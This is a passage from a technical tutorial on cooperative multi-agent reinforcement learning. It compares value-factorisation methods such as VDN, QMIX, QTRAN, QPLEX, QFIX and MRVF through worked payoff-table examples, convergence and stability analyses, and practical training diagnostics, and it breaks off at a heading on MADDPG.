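Here a* combines the agents' individually best actions at the next step. One backward pass trains the agents' networks and the hypernetworks together. Rashid and colleagues give each agent's network its previous action as well as its current observation, because with random exploration the agent can't infer that action from its utilities. They also avoid using ReLU in the mixing network. ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, so with non-negative weights, negative utilities would often produce zeros and cut off the gradient to every agent.

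### One QMIX update by hand

Suppose the chosen actions have utilities 2 and 3, and the mixing weights are 0.5 and 1, with no bias or hidden layer. The team reward is 1, the discount is 0.9, and the best next utilities are 2 and 4. The next state would normally produce its own weights, but assume they are the same.

- Estimate: 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 3 = 4
- Value of the next step: 0.5 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 5
- Target: 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5
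- Error: 5.5 − 4 = 1.5

The gradient of the squared error with respect to each utility is −2 × error × weight, or −1.5 for agent 1 and −3 for agent 2. Agent 2 gets twice the credit because its weight is twice as large. If the utilities were adjusted directly, rather than through network parameters, a learning rate of 0.1 would raise them to 2.15 and 3.30 and the estimate to 4.375. VDN would divide the credit equally. Its estimate would be 5, its target 6.4 and its error 1.4, so both gradients would be −2.8.

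The same error also trains the mixing weights. Their gradients are −2 × error × utility, or −6 and −9, and they backpropagate into the hypernetworks. The error therefore changes how the team value depends on the state, as well as the agents' utility estimates for their actions.

A mixing weight is the slope of the team estimate with respect to one agent's value in that state. Training adjusts these slopes to make the predictions fit, so they don't measure how much of the reward each agent earned. In this example, agent 2 would receive the larger update even if agent 1 had earned the whole point. An agent whose weight is close to zero learns almost nothing from the step.

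### What the monotonic restriction rules out

QMIX can represent any joint value in which each agent's ranking of its own actions stays the same whatever its teammates do at that moment. The 0–1–1–8 game meets this condition because B is better than A against either partner action. If the 0 becomes a 2, the game no longer meets it, because A is then better against A and B is better against B. QMIX's closest approximation still gets the best cell and its value right. The running game violates the condition more severely, and a trained QMIX rates A lowest there.

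Partial observability adds another limit, since an agent ranks its actions from its local history, which may not reveal the state. If the ranking is wrong for the actual state, the mixing network can't reverse it, because its weights can't be negative.

### Loosening the restriction through the loss

QTRAN, the method that Son and colleagues introduced along with IGM, drops the constrained mixing network. It trains three things: utilities, a joint value network Q with no monotonic restriction, and a correction V(h) that depends on the joint history alone. Write ã for the joint action made of the agents' individually best choices. QTRAN then asks that

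Σ Q_i(h_i, a_i) − Q(h, a) + V(h) = 0 if a = ã, and ≥ 0 otherwise

The sum of the agents' utilities, plus the correction, must equal the joint value Q at the chosen joint action ã and be at least Q at every other joint action. When this holds, no other joint action can have a higher Q than ã. Training uses three losses. The first fits Q to the usual Q-learning target, the second penalises any gap between the corrected sum and Q at ã, and the third penalises the corrected sum when it is below Q at the stored joint action.

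Son and colleagues' result on the running game illustrates the inequality. One agent's utilities were 3.84 for A, −2.06 for B and −2.25 for C, and the other's were 4.16, 2.29 and 2.29. The sum at (A, A) is 8.00, the correct value. When the first agent plays A and the second plays B, the sum is 6.13, far above the true −12, but it is still below 8, so the agents still choose (A, A). The joint network recovered all nine payoffs to within 0.02.

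The penalties encourage the condition but, unlike a network structure, don't guarantee it. While they are above zero, the agents' choices may differ from the best joint action under Q. The inequality also constrains the values of inferior actions only loosely, so the sum for a terrible joint action can be just below the maximum. A variant, QTRAN-alt, requires the sum to equal the joint value for some action of each agent, which widens the gap between the sums for the best joint action and for worse ones.

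In a predator-prey game that punished solo catches, both QTRAN variants beat VDN and QMIX, but the original version never reached a positive score with four predators and the highest penalty. On the StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge (SMAC), a set of small battles in which each unit acts on its own view, Rashid and colleagues found that QTRAN learned much more slowly than VDN and QMIX in one easy scenario and performed poorly in another.

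How much QTRAN can represent is disputed. Amato writes that it can't represent every joint value that satisfies IGM, and points out that the QTRAN paper proves only that its condition implies IGM. For finitely many histories and actions, however, the condition excludes none of these joint values. Multiplying every utility by the same small positive number leaves each agent's ranking of its actions unchanged and brings the sums of utilities so close together that the inequality holds at every inferior joint action. Son and colleagues' joint network is more restrictive because it adds up features from the agents' networks, which they acknowledge reduces its expressive power.

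*Weighted QMIX* (Rashid, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) treats QMIX as a least-squares fit that weights errors on all joint actions equally. It keeps QMIX's monotonic network but gives less weight to errors on all but the best joint action, because the team plays only that one.

A variant of the running game with a penalty of −20 instead of −12 shows the effect. A monotonic fit that ranks A highest can give (A, A) its true value of 8, but the other eight cells must share the value −10, for a squared error of 8 × 100 = 800. A fit that ranks A lowest gives the five cells containing an A the value −14.4 and fits the zeros exactly, for an error of 627. No other ranking does better, so the equal-weight fit picks the wrong action. If every cell except (A, A) has half weight, the errors become 400 and 523, and ranking A highest gives the lower error. The weight has to shrink as the penalty grows.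 It must be below 0.64 at −20 and below about 0.09 at −100.

At −12, the fit to the running game that ranks A highest has an error of 288, while the table that the weighted QMIX paper prints as an example of a wrong equal-weight fit has an error of 400. QMIX's poor results on that exact game therefore come from how it trains as well as from what it can represent.

The learner doesn't know the best joint action in advance, so it needs a stand-in. Weighted QMIX trains a second, unconstrained mixing network, Q̂, alongside Q_tot, and both use the target

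y = r + γ Q̂⁻(h′, s′, a*)

where the utilities behind Q_tot pick a*. The optimistic version gives full weight to any sample whose target exceeds Q_tot, since an undervalued action might be the best one, and weight α to the rest. The central version gives full weight to the joint action that currently looks best and to any action whose target beats that action's value under Q̂.

Rashid and colleagues prove that some α above zero recovers the best joint action for any joint value, and that the idealised algorithm converges to the optimal policy. The proof assumes tabular values, full observability and exact optimisation. Amato notes that it does not extend to partial observability or neural networks. In practice, the method requires training a second network and tuning the weight α. The agents still act on a monotonic Q_tot, whose values for the down-weighted actions can be very inaccurate.

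### Covering every joint value that satisfies IGM

*QPLEX* (2020) builds the full class into the network structure. It splits each utility into V_i, the utility of the agent's best action, and an advantage A_i, which is the utility of the chosen action minus V_i. The advantage is 0 for the best action and negative for any worse one. After rescaling both parts with weights that depend on the joint history, it forms the joint value

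Q(h, a) = Σ V_i + Σ λ_i(h, a) A_i, with every λ_i positive

The values don't depend on actions, so they don't affect which action each agent chooses. Each λ_i is positive and can't turn a negative advantage into a positive one, so the joint advantage is zero only when every agent plays its best action. But λ_i can depend on the whole joint action, which gives the method its extra freedom.

The running game needs a λ that depends on the joint action. Suppose the agents' values add up to 8, and each agent's advantage is 0 for A and −1 for B and C. If only one agent chooses B or C, a λ of 20 for that agent gives 8 − 20 = −12. If both do, a λ of 4 for each gives 8 − 4 − 4 = 0. Moving away from A therefore lowers the joint value by 20 when one agent does it but by only 4 per agent when both do, which no monotonic function of the utilities can represent. *QPLEX* reports learned joint values for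 this game that are all within 0.2 of the payoffs.

The claim to cover all IGM functions assumes that the weights λ_i take the joint history as input. Common implementations use the true state instead, and Amato points out that the claim then no longer holds in partially observed tasks. Many different joint histories can lead to the same state, and weights that depend on the state instead of the history can't distinguish between them, even when the same joint mistake would lower the team value by different amounts. The utilities can't fully compensate, because each one depends only on its own agent's history.

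Marchesini, Baisero and colleagues (2024) analysed this mismatch between theory and code in *On Stateful Value Factorization in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The implementations that use the state still satisfy IGM, because each agent chooses actions using its own utilities, but QPLEX loses its completeness. Giving QPLEX both the state and the joint history restores it.

QPLEX is also large. Baisero and colleagues show that most of its parts are unnecessary, and that a much simpler formula covers every IGM function:

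Q(h, a) = w(h, a) × (A_1 + … + A_n) + b(h), with w positive

A single weight w for the whole team replaces the separate λ_i. In the running game, b is 8, and w is 20 when one agent leaves A and 4 when both do. The formula also suggests a way to repair older methods. QFIX takes VDN or QMIX, subtracts its maximum to get a joint advantage, and passes that through w and b. The version they tested, Q+FIX, adds the correction to the original value:

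Q(h, a) = Q_old(h, a) + w(h, a) A_old(h, a) + b(h), with w greater than −1

Training starts close to the familiar method, and the correction only has to learn what that method misses. No gradients flow through A_old. This trick, borrowed from QPLEX, improves results, but nobody fully understands why. In some runs, an extra penalty keeps the correction small for about the first 5% of training.

They tested three versions. Q+FIX-sum repairs VDN, Q+FIX-mono repairs QMIX, and Q+FIX-lin gives each agent its own weight, much as QPLEX does. The main test was SMACv2, a successor to SMAC with randomised unit types, in nine scenarios that combine three StarCraft races with teams of 5, 10 and 20. For battles with the Protoss race, the mixing models had these numbers of parameters:

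| Method | 5 agents | 10 agents | 20 agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| QMIX | 38,000 | 83,000 | 201,000 |
| QPLEX | 135,000 | 326,000 | 882,000 |
| Q+FIX-sum | 20,000 | 50,000 | 138,000 |
| Q+FIX-mono | 54,000 | 180,000 | 743,000 |
| Q+FIX-lin | 21,000 | 51,000 | 140,000 |

VDN was competitive only in its repaired version. In six of the nine scenarios, QMIX learned quickly but levelled off too low. QPLEX did very well in four scenarios, lagged in three and was unstable in two. Averaged over all nine, the Q+FIX versions finished ahead of QPLEX, though only by a small margin once outliers were excluded. With five runs per scenario, so small a margin is weak evidence that the repaired methods achieve higher returns. There is stronger evidence that they perform about as well with a much smaller mixer, at least for the sum and lin versions.

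Baisero and colleagues also ran 20 seeds on each of three layouts of Overcooked, a cooking game for two agents. The repaired QMIX did best there, but the comparison did not include QPLEX.

Hu, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Monotonicity*, drop the requirement that the weights in QMIX's mixing network be non-negative, so the network can represent joint values that violate IGM. They argue that if the agents mostly follow their current utilities while exploring, training moves away from solutions that violate IGM. They prove this for a single state with a known payoff table.

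Until IGM holds, the individually best actions may not maximise Q_tot, which makes the usual target unreliable. Hu and colleagues therefore build the target from the next action the team actually took. Their method beat QMIX, QPLEX and QTRAN on three hard SMAC maps and three football tasks, with five runs each. It also used a bonus for visiting unfamiliar states, so the improvement can't all be attributed to removing the constraint.

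### What each method can represent

| Method | Joint values it can represent | How it secures IGM |
|---|---|---|
| VDN | Sums of one term per agent | By structure |
| QMIX | Those where no agent's ranking of its actions depends on teammates' current actions | By structure |
| QTRAN | Any that its joint network can fit | Only as far as the penalties reach zero |
| Weighted QMIX | The same as QMIX for the value that agents act on, and any for the second network | By structure for the first, not at all for the second |
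| QPLEX | All that satisfy IGM if the weights read the joint history, fewer if they read only the state | By structure |
| QFIX and Q+FIX | The same as QPLEX | By structure |
| QMIX without the constraint | Any that its mixing network can fit, including some that violate IGM | Through training, with no guarantee |

For VDN and QMIX, the table assumes that each agent's history is enough to rank its actions. A wider class of value functions lets a network represent more joint values, but even a network that can represent the right one may learn a wrong one from its training data.

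### When a value method suits the task

Value methods work best with discrete actions. Each agent has to find the action with the highest utility at every step, which is easy for the 7 to 70 actions of a SMAC unit, but an agent can't compare every possible value of a motor torque. COMIX, an extension of QMIX, searches for the maximum by sampling candidate actions. Rashid and colleagues report that it beat MADDPG on simulated robots, so continuous actions aren't ruled out. Dividing a torque into a few levels is simpler if the task tolerates coarse control.

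They also suit tasks where experience is hard to collect. They can store episodes in a replay buffer and train on each one many times, even after the policy has changed, whereas on-policy methods such as COMA and MAPPO learn mainly from fresh data. On SMAC, independent Q-learning, VDN and QMIX all clearly beat COMA, which Rashid and colleagues attribute to this reuse. The algorithms also differ in other ways, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reuse. The advantage should shrink when a fast simulator can run thousands of copies of the task at once.

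The agents must share a single reward, because agents with conflicting goals have no single joint value to maximise. The learned policies are deterministic once exploration ends. This does not lower the best achievable return in a Dec-POMDP, which always has a deterministic optimal joint policy, but it is a weakness against opponents who can learn to predict the team.

The main consideration in choosing a method is whether an agent's best action depends on what its teammates do at the same instant. VDN or QMIX may be enough for routers or delivery robots that mostly work independently, and both are easy to debug. If two robots must lift together or not at all, a method from the full IGM class is safer. Q+FIX-sum is one such method and requires only a small addition to a working VDN. Its extra weights should receive the joint history as well as the state.

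## When a split value settles on the wrong joint action

Methods that split a team value can train smoothly and still leave the agents with a poor joint action. In the running payoff game, the reward is 8 for (A, A), −12 when only one agent plays A, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the training data contain all nine joint actions equally often, and VDN fits its sum of utilities to the rewards by least squares. The best additive estimate for a cell is its row average plus its column average minus the average of the whole table. Row A averages −5.33, rows B and C average −4, the column averages are the same, and the whole table averages −4.44. The estimate for (A, A) is therefore −5.33 − 5.33 + 4.44 = −6.22.

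| VDN's estimate | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | −6.22 | −4.89 | −4.89 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |
| Agent 1 plays C | −4.89 | −3.56 | −3.56 |

The best joint action gets the lowest estimate, so each agent picks B or C and the team earns 0. More data with the same mix of joint actions won't help, because these estimates are already the best fit. Changing the outcome requires a different mix or a function class that can represent more tables.

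### How a sum assigns credit

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Understanding Cooperative Multi-Agent Q-Learning with Value Factorization*, study both options with an idealised model of training called fitted Q-iteration. It starts from a dataset of steps and repeats two operations:

1. Compute a target y = r + γ max Q_tot(h′, a′) for every step in the data, holding the current estimate fixed.
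2. Replace the estimate with the member of the function class that has the smallest squared error against those targets.

The model leaves out learning rates, network training and limited data. It also assumes that each agent's latest observation reveals the true state, which removes the hardest part of a Dec-POMDP. Wang and colleagues make this assumption because no algorithm can guarantee an optimal policy in general Dec-POMDPs with an infinite horizon.

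For VDN, the second operation has an exact solution if the agents chose their actions independently when they collected the data and every joint action had some chance of occurring. When all agents see the state itself, the solution is

Q_i(a_i) = E[y | a_i] − (n − 1)/n × E[y]

plus constants that cancel in the sum. The first term is the average target when agent i plays a_i and its teammates act as they did in the data. The second is most of the average target over everyone's actions. In the running game, an agent's utility is −5.33 + 2.22 = −3.11 for A and −4 + 2.22 = −1.78 for B or C, and adding two of these reproduces the table above.

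Subtracting an average in this way compares an action with what the team would have received on average. COMA, an actor-critic method, makes such a comparison by design, whereas VDN's comparison results from fitting a sum. VDN subtracts only (n − 1)/n of the average, which keeps the total of the agents' values correct. If every joint action gives a reward of 1, two VDN agents each learn a value of 1/2, while subtracting the full average would leave both with zero. The missing constant wouldn't matter for a policy gradient, but it would make a Q-learner's next targets wrong.

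The comparison doesn't protect the agents from relative overgeneralisation, because the subtracted term is the same for all of an agent's actions and so leaves their order unchanged. In a one-step game, VDN therefore ranks each agent's actions exactly as independent learners would if they trained on the same data.

### When the values grow without limit

In tasks with several steps, fitting errors carry over into later targets. Wang and colleagues construct a two-agent example with two states. In the main state, the team gets a reward of 1 if both agents play their first action and 0 otherwise. The team stays in this state unless both agents play their second action, which moves them permanently to a state with no reward. The best policy is for both agents to keep playing the first action, which gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − γ), or 10 if γ is 0.9.

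Start from this correct value and give the data all four joint actions equally often. The targets are 1 + 0.9 × 10 = 10 when both play the first action, 9 when only one does, and 0 when neither does. The best additive fit to 10, 9, 9 and 0 is 12, 7, 7 and 2. The next round builds its targets from 12 instead of 10 and arrives at 14.25, and the round after that reaches 16.8. If V is the current value of the main state, each round replaces it with

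0.75 + 1.25 γV

once the value of the dead end has faded to zero. This grows without limit whenever γ exceeds 0.8, whatever the starting estimate. Deep VDN diverged on the same task. The agents' choices stay correct here, because the first action always keeps the higher utility, so the returns alone wouldn't reveal the problem.

Training on data from the current policy can remove the divergence. If each agent plays its second action with probability q, the factor multiplying V becomes γ(1 + q²). With random actions at a rate of ε = 0.1, q is 0.05, and the estimate settles at about 10.2 for γ = 0.9. For γ = 0.99, it settles near 133, a third above the true value of 100, and it still diverges if ε is above about 0.2.

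Wang and colleagues prove a general version for VDN. If the agents collect fresh data in every round with a small enough ε, and the optimal policy is unique, then at least one fixed point yields that policy, and estimates that get close enough to that fixed point stay close. The proof requires a tiny ε. For five agents with ten actions each, the upper bound on ε is divided by 25 × 100,000 × 64 = 160 million, before accounting for the size of the rewards.

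This result is also only local. In the running game, fresh data keep the agents on whichever action they already prefer. Suppose both agents prefer the same action and explore at ε = 0.1, so each plays that action with probability 0.933. If they prefer A, A averages 6.67 and B averages −11.2, so they stay with A. If they prefer B, A averages −11.3 and B averages −0.4, so they stay with B.

With a richer function class, fitted Q-iteration can converge to the optimal values from any start. If the class contains every joint value that satisfies IGM, and each agent can read the state from its observation, the class can fit any table of targets exactly. Convergence then follows as long as the data include every joint action.

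To test this, Wang and colleagues trained VDN, QTRAN and QPLEX on fixed datasets collected during VDN's own online training on nine StarCraft maps. They added the true state to each agent's observation to match the theory. QTRAN and QPLEX learned well, but VDN performed poorly. This supports the claim about function classes, although only where agents see the full state. The convergence proof also assumes that every round finds the best fit, which gradient descent may not do.

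### A mixer with no constraint

Hu and colleagues drop QMIX's constraint on the mixing weights, and their case for doing so rests on how training moves. A free mixer can fit the running game perfectly and still mislead the agents. Give each agent a utility of −1 for A and 0 for B and C, and combine the utilities x and y as

Q_tot = 12x + 12y + 32xy

This gives 8 when both play A, −12 when one does, and 0 when neither does. Every payoff is correct, but both agents prefer B or C to A. The paper's first theorem shows that if the agents act uniformly at random, infinitely many solutions fit the payoffs with zero loss, and some of them, like this one, violate IGM. Nothing in training favours the solutions that satisfy it.

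They then let the behaviour depend on the utilities, as it does in practice. Each agent picks actions by a softmax rule, which gives higher-utility actions a higher probability and becomes greedy as its temperature τ falls to zero. The loss is

L(q) = Σ_a μ(a) (y(a) − Q_tot(a))²

where q lists all the agents' utilities, y(a) is the true payoff and μ(a) is the probability of joint action a. Hu and colleagues model training as a gradient flow, in which q moves continuously downhill: dq/dt = −∇L(q). A point where the flow stops is stable if the loss curves upwards around it. If the loss curves downwards in some direction, the point is an unstable saddle, and a small disturbance sends training away from it.

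Under near-greedy behaviour, zero-loss solutions that satisfy IGM are stable, according to their second theorem. According to the third, every zero-loss solution that violates IGM is a saddle. If both were true, training would leave the misleading solution above and end at (A, A). The analysis assumes a single state, one best joint action and no ties among an agent's best actions.

### Testing the saddle argument

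The proof of the third theorem changes one agent's action from its current choice to its part in the best joint action. Let g be the joint action that the agents currently prefer and g′ the joint action after that one change. The proof puts the curvature of the loss in this direction at roughly

−(C/τ) [y(g′) − y(g)], with C positive

This is negative, as it must be for a saddle, if the change raises the payoff. According to the main text, such a change always exists when g isn't the best joint action. But none exists at (B, B) in the running game, because (B, B) is a Nash equilibrium.

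The appendix doesn't cover this case. It defines g′ as g with one agent's action replaced, then repeats that g′ must have a higher payoff because g isn't optimal. Moving one agent from (B, B) to A lowers the payoff by 12, so the formula gives an upward curvature of +12C/τ. The theorem uses the gap between the best joint action and the current one, which is 8 here, but the agents gain that 8 only if both change actions at once.

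There is a more basic problem, which affects every game. The loss is a sum of squares with positive weights, so it can't fall below zero. A zero-loss solution is already at the bottom, and no direction leads down from it, so it can't be a saddle. The curvature there in any direction v is

2 Σ_a μ(a) (∇Q_tot(a) · v)²

which is never negative. The changing behaviour probabilities add nothing, because they multiply errors that are all zero. Hu and colleagues' appendix derives a similar square for the solutions that satisfy IGM, and no step of that derivation relies on IGM. The same holds in an actual run on this game: once every prediction equals its target, no sample produces an update. If near-greedy exploration does steer a free mixer to good solutions, it must do so on the way there, and the theorems don't describe that stage.

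### What the free mixer achieved

Hu and colleagues showed experimentally that the method can still work, using a version of the running game with 12 instead of 8 in the best cell. Their mixer learned all nine payoffs to one decimal place, and both agents strongly preferred A, whereas QMIX's agents preferred B and C. This version is milder, though. Against a random partner, A now averages (12 − 12 − 12)/3 = −4, the same as B and C, so the average payoffs don't steer the agents away from A at the start.

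In their harder game, (A, A) pays 12, any joint action containing C pays 10, and the rest pay 0. From (C, C), neither agent can improve the payoff by changing its action alone, and the saddle formula gives zero. The free mixer still found (A, A), which the proof can't explain. QTRAN also recovered both tables. Hu and colleagues count QPLEX as a failure because many of its values were wrong, as low as −44 where the payoff was 0, but its agents also chose (A, A) in both games.

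The StarCraft ablations, which remove or add one ingredient at a time, matter more for choosing a method. With only the constraint removed, the method did very poorly on the hard map 3s5z_vs_3s6z. It beat QMIX only when it also used both the target built from the team's actual next actions and the bonus for unfamiliar states. Here the target was averaged over several numbers of steps, and the bonus was the error of a network that learns to predict the output of a fixed random network. Adding the same target and bonus to ordinary QMIX brought no consistent gain.

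The full method was not always ahead either. On the map 5m_vs_6m it learned more slowly than QMIX and ended at about the same level, and on MMM2 it was slightly slower. In the football tasks it improved slowly and then sharply. Hu and colleagues attribute this to escapes from saddle points, but zero-loss solutions aren't saddles, so there must be another explanation for the curves.

### Stable points

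Tao, Wang and colleagues (2026) ask a related question about methods that keep some structure in the mixer, in *Breakthrough the Suboptimal Stable Point in Value-Factorization-Based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*. The greedy joint action combines each agent's individually best action. It determines which joint actions the team samples most and, in weighted QMIX, which samples get full weight. Gradients don't pass through either effect, but the loss changes when the greedy joint action changes.

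Their test for a joint action u has three steps:

1. Fix every such component as if u were the greedy joint action.
2. Minimise the loss.
3. Read off the new greedy joint action.

If the result is u again, u is a stable point, and training can settle there. The point is strongly stable if every minimiser returns u, and weakly stable if only some do, in which case training may drift away. A method that guarantees the best joint action needs that action to be strongly stable and every other action to be unstable. Tao and colleagues show that three methods designed to overcome QMIX's limits do not meet this condition.

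**Weighted QMIX** keeps a monotonic value but gives a smaller weight α to most joint actions other than the greedy one. Tao and colleagues found payoff tables in which the best joint action isn't stable for any α. A small table shows how this can happen:

| | Agent 2 plays A | Agent 2 plays B |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 plays A | 4 | 3 |
| Agent 1 plays B | −10 | 3 |

Suppose (A, A) is the greedy joint action, so it has weight 1 and the other cells have weight α. If agent 2 keeps preferring A, the estimate for (B, A) must be at least the estimate for (B, B). The best such fit sets both to −3.5, with a weighted squared error of 84.5α. If agent 2 prefers B, the best fit gives (A, A) and (A, B) the same value, between 3 and 4, with an error below α. The second fit has the lower error for every α, so agent 2 switches to B and the team gets 3.

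*Weighted QMIX* proves that a small enough α recovers the best joint action, which seems to contradict this. The difference appears to come from a tie in the second fit, where (A, A) and (A, B) share the highest Q_tot. The best joint action therefore still maximises Q_tot, but agent 2's own utility is higher for B.

**QPLEX** has the opposite problem. Its best joint action is stable, but worse ones can be stable too. Its joint value equals a team value V at the greedy joint action and can't exceed V anywhere else. In the running game, suppose the greedy joint action is (B, B) and the data are uniform. The payoff is 8 at (A, A) and 0 at (B, B), but the estimate for (A, A) can't exceed V, which is also the estimate for (B, B). V therefore settles at 4, halfway between the two payoffs, and the network fits the other seven cells exactly. The mixing weights at (A, A) shrink towards zero, which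 removes the gradient that would raise each agent's utility for A. Training stops with a total squared error of 32, although a solution with zero error exists.

These results are consistent with Wang and colleagues' convergence result for the full IGM class, which assumes that each round finds the best overall fit. Gradient descent may stop at a worse fit, depending on where it starts. In the *QPLEX* paper's own run, the method found the right table for the running game. Tao and colleagues also give a table on which QMIX easily finds the best joint action, while QPLEX has two worse stable points.

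ResQ (2022) adds a correction of zero or less to a monotonic value everywhere except at the greedy joint action. Its only stable point is the best joint action, but the stability is weak, so ResQ can find that action and then lose it. In an example with payoffs of 8, 5 and 3 on the diagonal, 0 where one agent takes the second action and the other takes the third, and −12 elsewhere, the monotonic part can be 8 in every cell except one, where it is 9. The correction then brings every cell to its true payoff, so the loss is zero. But the agents choose actions by the monotonic part, so they pick the cell with the 9, where the true payoff is 0.

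### A remedy in several rounds

Instead of seeking one fit that singles out the best joint action, Tao and colleagues let the team revise its choice several times within each step. They call the method multi-round value factorisation, or MRVF. It trains an unconstrained joint value network Q̂ alongside a monotonic mixer, and proceeds as follows:

1. In the first round, the monotonic value learns Q̂ as usual, and each agent picks its best action. Together these make a joint action u¹.
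2. In each later round, the monotonic value learns max(Q̂(u) − Q̂(uᵏ⁻¹), 0), the improvement over the previous round's joint action, with losses cut off at zero. The agents choose again, knowing uᵏ⁻¹.
3. If the new joint action doesn't have a higher Q̂ than the previous one, the team plays the previous one.

If the payoffs are 8, 3 and 5 on the diagonal and −12 around the 8, the first round may settle on the joint action with payoff 5. The second round's targets are then 3 for the best joint action and 0 for all others, so nothing penalises an agent for moving towards the 8.

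Tao and colleagues prove that an ideal monotonic fit never settles on a joint action with the lowest target, provided that the agents explore jointly and rarely. Each round therefore improves on the last until the team reaches the best joint action. The stopping rule in the third step is necessary because, in the round after that, all targets are zero and the agents could pick any joint action.

MRVF isn't strictly decentralised. In the published algorithm, each agent's network needs the previous round's joint action, and the stopping rule compares values from Q̂ even during evaluation. On most of the StarCraft maps, Q̂ also receives the true state. Tao and colleagues note that their method resembles several rounds of communication. Without communication between agents, it works only if every agent sees the same information and can compute all the rounds, as in a one-step game. When agents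 have separate observations, MRVF belongs among the communication methods.

The main test was a predator-prey task with eight predators and eight prey. Two predators that try to capture the same prey together earn 10. If a predator tries alone, the team receives a punishment of 0, 2 or 5.

| Punishment | What happened |
|---|---|
| 0 | All methods performed well |
| −2 | QMIX stopped capturing and earned about 0, weighted QMIX did adequately, and ResQ fluctuated |
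| −5 | The existing methods did badly, and MRVF performed best |

MRVF also led at −2. The share of its decisions that came from the second round rose from 30% with no punishment to nearly 50% at the highest punishment, while only about 5% came from the third round. A version without the cut-off at zero did worse, which supports the idea that strict improvement matters.

The advantage on StarCraft was smaller, and part of it has a different cause. Tao and colleagues say that knowing the others' intended actions, which QMIX's agents don't, helps an agent infer what the others see. They also argue that StarCraft seldom penalises a failure to coordinate. On the map 3s_vs_5z, damage to enemies accounts for 750 of the 1,000 points available, and one unit's choice in a single step has little effect. A method can therefore do well on these maps and still fail on tasks where agents must act together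 or not at all.

### Where the two papers disagree

Much of the apparent conflict comes from differences in method. Hu and colleagues study a free mixer at points where the error is zero, while Tao and colleagues study monotonic and IGM-based mixers, whose worse stable points usually have some error. Neither paper tests the other's method, so weighted QMIX's failure at −5 is not evidence against the free mixer, nor is the free mixer's success on two payoff tables evidence for weighted QMIX.

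They do conflict if we apply Tao and colleagues' test to a free mixer. For any joint action, a free mixer can fit all the payoffs exactly while the agents' utilities favour that action, as the formula with 12x + 12y + 32xy does for B and C. Every joint action, including the worst, is then at least weakly stable. Hu and colleagues' third theorem is therefore wrong in implying that only the best one survives.

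The papers also explain QPLEX's weak results differently. Hu and colleagues suggest that QPLEX's complexity makes it sensitive to its settings, but they don't test this. The stable points that Tao and colleagues found are a more specific explanation, and readers can check them by hand on a payoff table.

Hu and colleagues extended QMIX's exploration on StarCraft from 50,000 to 500,000 steps and saw no benefit. In predator-prey, Tao and colleagues extended it from 50,000 to a million steps, and QMIX learned to capture prey when the penalty was −2, though still not when it was −5. These results are compatible because more exploration helps only if a penalty obscures a better joint action, and StarCraft has few such cases.

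### Signs in a training run and what to try

A low training loss is weak evidence that a team has not settled on the wrong joint action. In a two-agent version of the predator-prey task with six actions, agents that avoid capturing and explore at ε = 0.05 try to capture together about once in 14,400 steps. Even if the estimate for that joint action is wrong by 12, it adds only 144/14,400 = 0.01 to the average squared error. Logging the error separately for steps on which two or more agents explored at once is more informative.

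The failure is easier to see in the team's returns and actions. The return may level off at what the team would earn by never attempting the joint task, and the agents may use the risky action less and less as exploration fades. Runs with different seeds may level off at different returns, which suggests that the starting point decided the outcome.

If the simulator can save and restore its state, it is possible to test directly for a coordination trap. The test starts from a few states where cooperation should raise the return, changes one agent's action, lets the team continue with its current policy, and records the return. It then does the same with two agents' actions changed at once. If only paired changes help, the team is in a coordination trap. In the running game, single changes from (B, B) give −12 or 0, and one paired change gives 8. Five agents with ten actions each have 45 single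 changes and 810 paired ones per state, so the test is practical for a handful of states but not for all. Random environments need several repeats of each change.

Value estimates above the largest possible reward per step divided by 1 − γ are diverging or badly overestimated, because no discounted return can exceed that limit. If the mixer has no constraint, another check is to sample some joint actions in each state and compare their Q_tot with that of the greedy joint action. If any has a higher Q_tot, the agents' greedy actions don't maximise Q_tot.

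Wang and colleagues' analysis suggests that fresher data, less random exploration and a richer function class can help when values diverge. In practice, this means using a smaller replay buffer, a lower ε, or a method such as Q+FIX-sum instead of VDN.

For a coordination trap, the simplest change is to let exploration fade more slowly. Another is to explore jointly, drawing one random joint action for the whole team with probability ε instead of letting each agent explore separately. In the example above, the pair would then try to capture together once in 720 steps, 20 times as often as with separate exploration. The agents need this shared random draw only during training.

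A designer who controls the reward can also start with a smaller penalty. In the running game, A is the better choice against a random partner whenever the penalty is below 8. With a penalty of 6, A averages −1.33 and B averages −2, so separate learners move towards A. Once each agent plays A more than 3/8 of the time, the penalty can return to 12 and A will still be the better choice.

If these steps fail, the next option is to train a method from the full IGM class with several seeds and keep the run that scores best with exploration off. An unconstrained mixer is worth testing only with Hu and colleagues' targets and exploration bonus, since removing the constraint alone did badly. If the agents can communicate reliably during execution, MRVF is also an option, with three rounds as its recommended starting point.

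## Training separate policies with a shared critic

Actor-critic methods give each agent its own policy and use the pooled information only to evaluate the actions those policies take. The critic never chooses an action, so its joint value can take any form and doesn't have to satisfy IGM. However, the actors must improve separately, which causes most of the difficulties with these methods.

### The basic loop

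The joint policy is a product of the agents' policies, so its logarithm is a sum, and only one term of that sum depends on agent i's parameters ψ_i. The gradient of the team's expected reward therefore splits into one piece per agent:

∇J_i = E[ Q(h, a) ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i) ]

Each agent supplies the second factor from its own policy, and the critic supplies the first. In practice, most implementations learn the simpler value V(h) of the joint history and estimate from it how much better a step turned out than expected:

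1. Play an episode. Each agent draws its actions from π_i(a_i | h_i) and adds each action and observation to its own history.
2. For each step, compute δ = r + γV(h′) − V(h) from the joint histories.
3. Move the critic's parameters by β δ ∇V(h), where β is the critic's learning rate.
4. Move each actor's parameters by α γᵗ δ ∇ log π_i(a_i | h_i).
5. Discard the episode and play a new one with the updated actors. When training ends, discard the critic too.

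Step 5 is necessary because V estimates the return of the agents' current, separate policies, not the return a central controller could achieve. Most code leaves out the factor γᵗ, which adds a bias that is usually small.

Suppose a step gives a reward of 1, γ is 0.9, V(h) is 4 and V(h′) is 5. Then δ is 1 + 4.5 − 4 = 1.5, which is positive, so every agent's action becomes more likely. This includes the action of an agent that did nothing useful, because the basic loop does not distinguish between the agents' contributions.

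### MADDPG: continuous actions and replayed data

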